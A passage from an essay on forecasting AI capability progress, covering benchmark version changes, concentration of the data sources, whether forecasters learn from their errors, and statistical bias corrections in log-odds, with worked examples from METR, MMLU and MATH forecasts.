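Changes to the tests are a subtler problem. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, including corrections, contamination findings and tests that had become too easy. METR had replaced its set of time-horizon tasks, and Costa found that for the seven systems with results on both versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

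A forecast made on the old version can thus look too slow purely because METR changed the test. This may have happened with the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because the trend was faster on METR's new version. Dividing 5.5 by 1.2, the estimated ratio between doubling times on the old and new versions, gives 4.6 months, so the new version alone might account for more than half of the change. But the ratio is estimated from only seven systems, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the new version could explain anywhere from almost none of the change to all of it.

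Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a step on one test matched a step of almost the same size on the other (a ratio of 0.98). The ratio was 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. This modestly supports using log-odds, but six systems are too few to detect a departure from a ratio of 1 much smaller than 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 systems on the two pairs of tests.

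The audit also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Although the data include 16 sources, Costa calculates that they are as concentrated as 1.85 equally large ones (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares). He doesn't blame METR, whose documentation made much of the audit possible. But if METR's tasks suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 measurements will err in the same direction, and a forecaster who treats them as independent confirmations will be far too confident.

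### Whether forecasters learn

Forecasters did well on benchmarks in 2023 and 2025, then underestimated progress again in 2026. In both good rounds they had just seen a jump in results, from Minerva on MATH before the 2023 forecasts and from o3 on FrontierMath during the survey for 2025. People seem to raise their forecasts to the new level after a jump and then miss the next jump.

Telling forecasters about their past errors hasn't reliably improved their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of the 2022 tournament in September 2025, but two to three months later its expert panel's median forecast for the best LiveCodeBench Pro score by 2030 was still only 33%. Forecasters disagreed considerably, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60%.

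Todd believes he did learn. He says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped expecting the slower trend and stopped adding points, and that his forecasts became more accurate. His time-horizon forecast of six hours, twice what most panellists expected, supports this, but it is a single forecast.

Some forecasters had less need to raise their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st among more than 400 entrants to the 2025 survey. They did worst relative to others on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress than occurred. Raising everyone's forecasts would have made theirs worse on those two questions.

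Forecasters may also be learning at a reasonable speed while AI progress speeds up. Someone who estimates the pace from the past two years will always be behind if the pace keeps rising. Even the past pace is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the computing power developers need to reach the same performance falls by a factor of three each year, but the data are consistent with any factor from two to six. Over three years, that range compounds to a gain of anywhere from 8-fold to 216-fold.

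### Estimating a correction

A rational forecast has no predictable drift, so a forecaster who expects her forecast to be too low should already have raised it. To find out by how much, she can convert the forecasts and results of her resolved questions to log-odds and average the differences. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for the four benchmarks that use percentages had errors of −0.79 bits for SWE-bench Verified, +1.48 for Cybench, +0.82 for OSWorld and +0.04 for FrontierMath. The errors average +0.39 bits, so the forecasts were slightly too low overall.

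The standard error of that average is about 0.49 bits even if the four questions are unrelated, and larger if they aren't. An average of 0.39 is therefore consistent with no bias. The usual answer is to apply only part of the correction, multiplying it by a weight

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error and τ is the typical size of such biases, which she has to estimate from other groups or guess. If τ is 0.5 bits, the weight is about one half and the correction shrinks to 0.2 bits. That moves a forecast of 60% to about 63%.

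She then has to test the correction on questions she did not use to estimate it. Otherwise it will nearly always look good, because she chose it to fit the errors it is supposed to remove. She fixes its size, applies it to forecasts for later events, and compares the log scores with and without it. Costa asks for a similar procedure, with the rules fixed in advance, and wants forecasters to repeat the check whenever a benchmark changes.

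Steinhardt's contest shows what can happen. In June 2022, the forecasts were 2.80 bits too low on MATH and 0.64 too low on MMLU, an average of 1.72. Suppose someone had applied this to the forecasts for June 2023. The Hypermind median for MMLU stood at 72.5% in July 2022. For MATH, take a forecaster whose median was already exactly right, as Steinhardt's and the Metaculus crowd's nearly were:

| Correction | MMLU forecast (result 86.4%) | MATH forecast (result 69.6%) |
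|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 69.6% |
| Half (0.86 bits) | 82.7% | 80.6% |
| Full (1.72 bits) | 89.7% | 88.3% |

The full correction nearly fixes the MMLU forecast but makes the MATH forecast much worse, and the half correction does about as much harm as good. The MATH forecasters had already adjusted to Minerva, so the correction double-counted that news. Any published correction risks this, because forecasters who read about it may raise their own numbers before anyone else applies it.

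Correcting a forecast for being too fast can also overshoot. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and used that estimate to move the scenario's dates later. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. If METR's rough estimate of the speed-up is right, continuing to slow the scenario by a third would have made its forecast of the speed-up less accurate.

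Since the big misses come in jumps, widening a forecast may work better than shifting it. Suppose a forecaster keeps 80% of the probability on her original forecast and spreads the other 20% over much higher scores. In an ordinary year, this increases her surprise by at most 0.32 bits. If her original forecast gave a jump of the observed size a 1% chance and the added part gives it 30%, the new forecast gives it 6.8%, which reduces her surprise at such a jump by 2.8 bits. The change lowers her average surprise if jumps come more often than about one year in ten.

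Bias corrections estimated from benchmark forecasts shouldn't be applied to other kinds of question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that someone can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and badly calibrated on when machines will match humans. The second question has no resolved forecasts from which to estimate a bias.

AI progress may become harder to forecast as politics and the economy influence it more. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, mostly held up, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Forecasters predicted capabilities well by extending straight lines on a logarithmic graph, and Nardo argues that this method either can't be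 applied to politics or gives the wrong answer.
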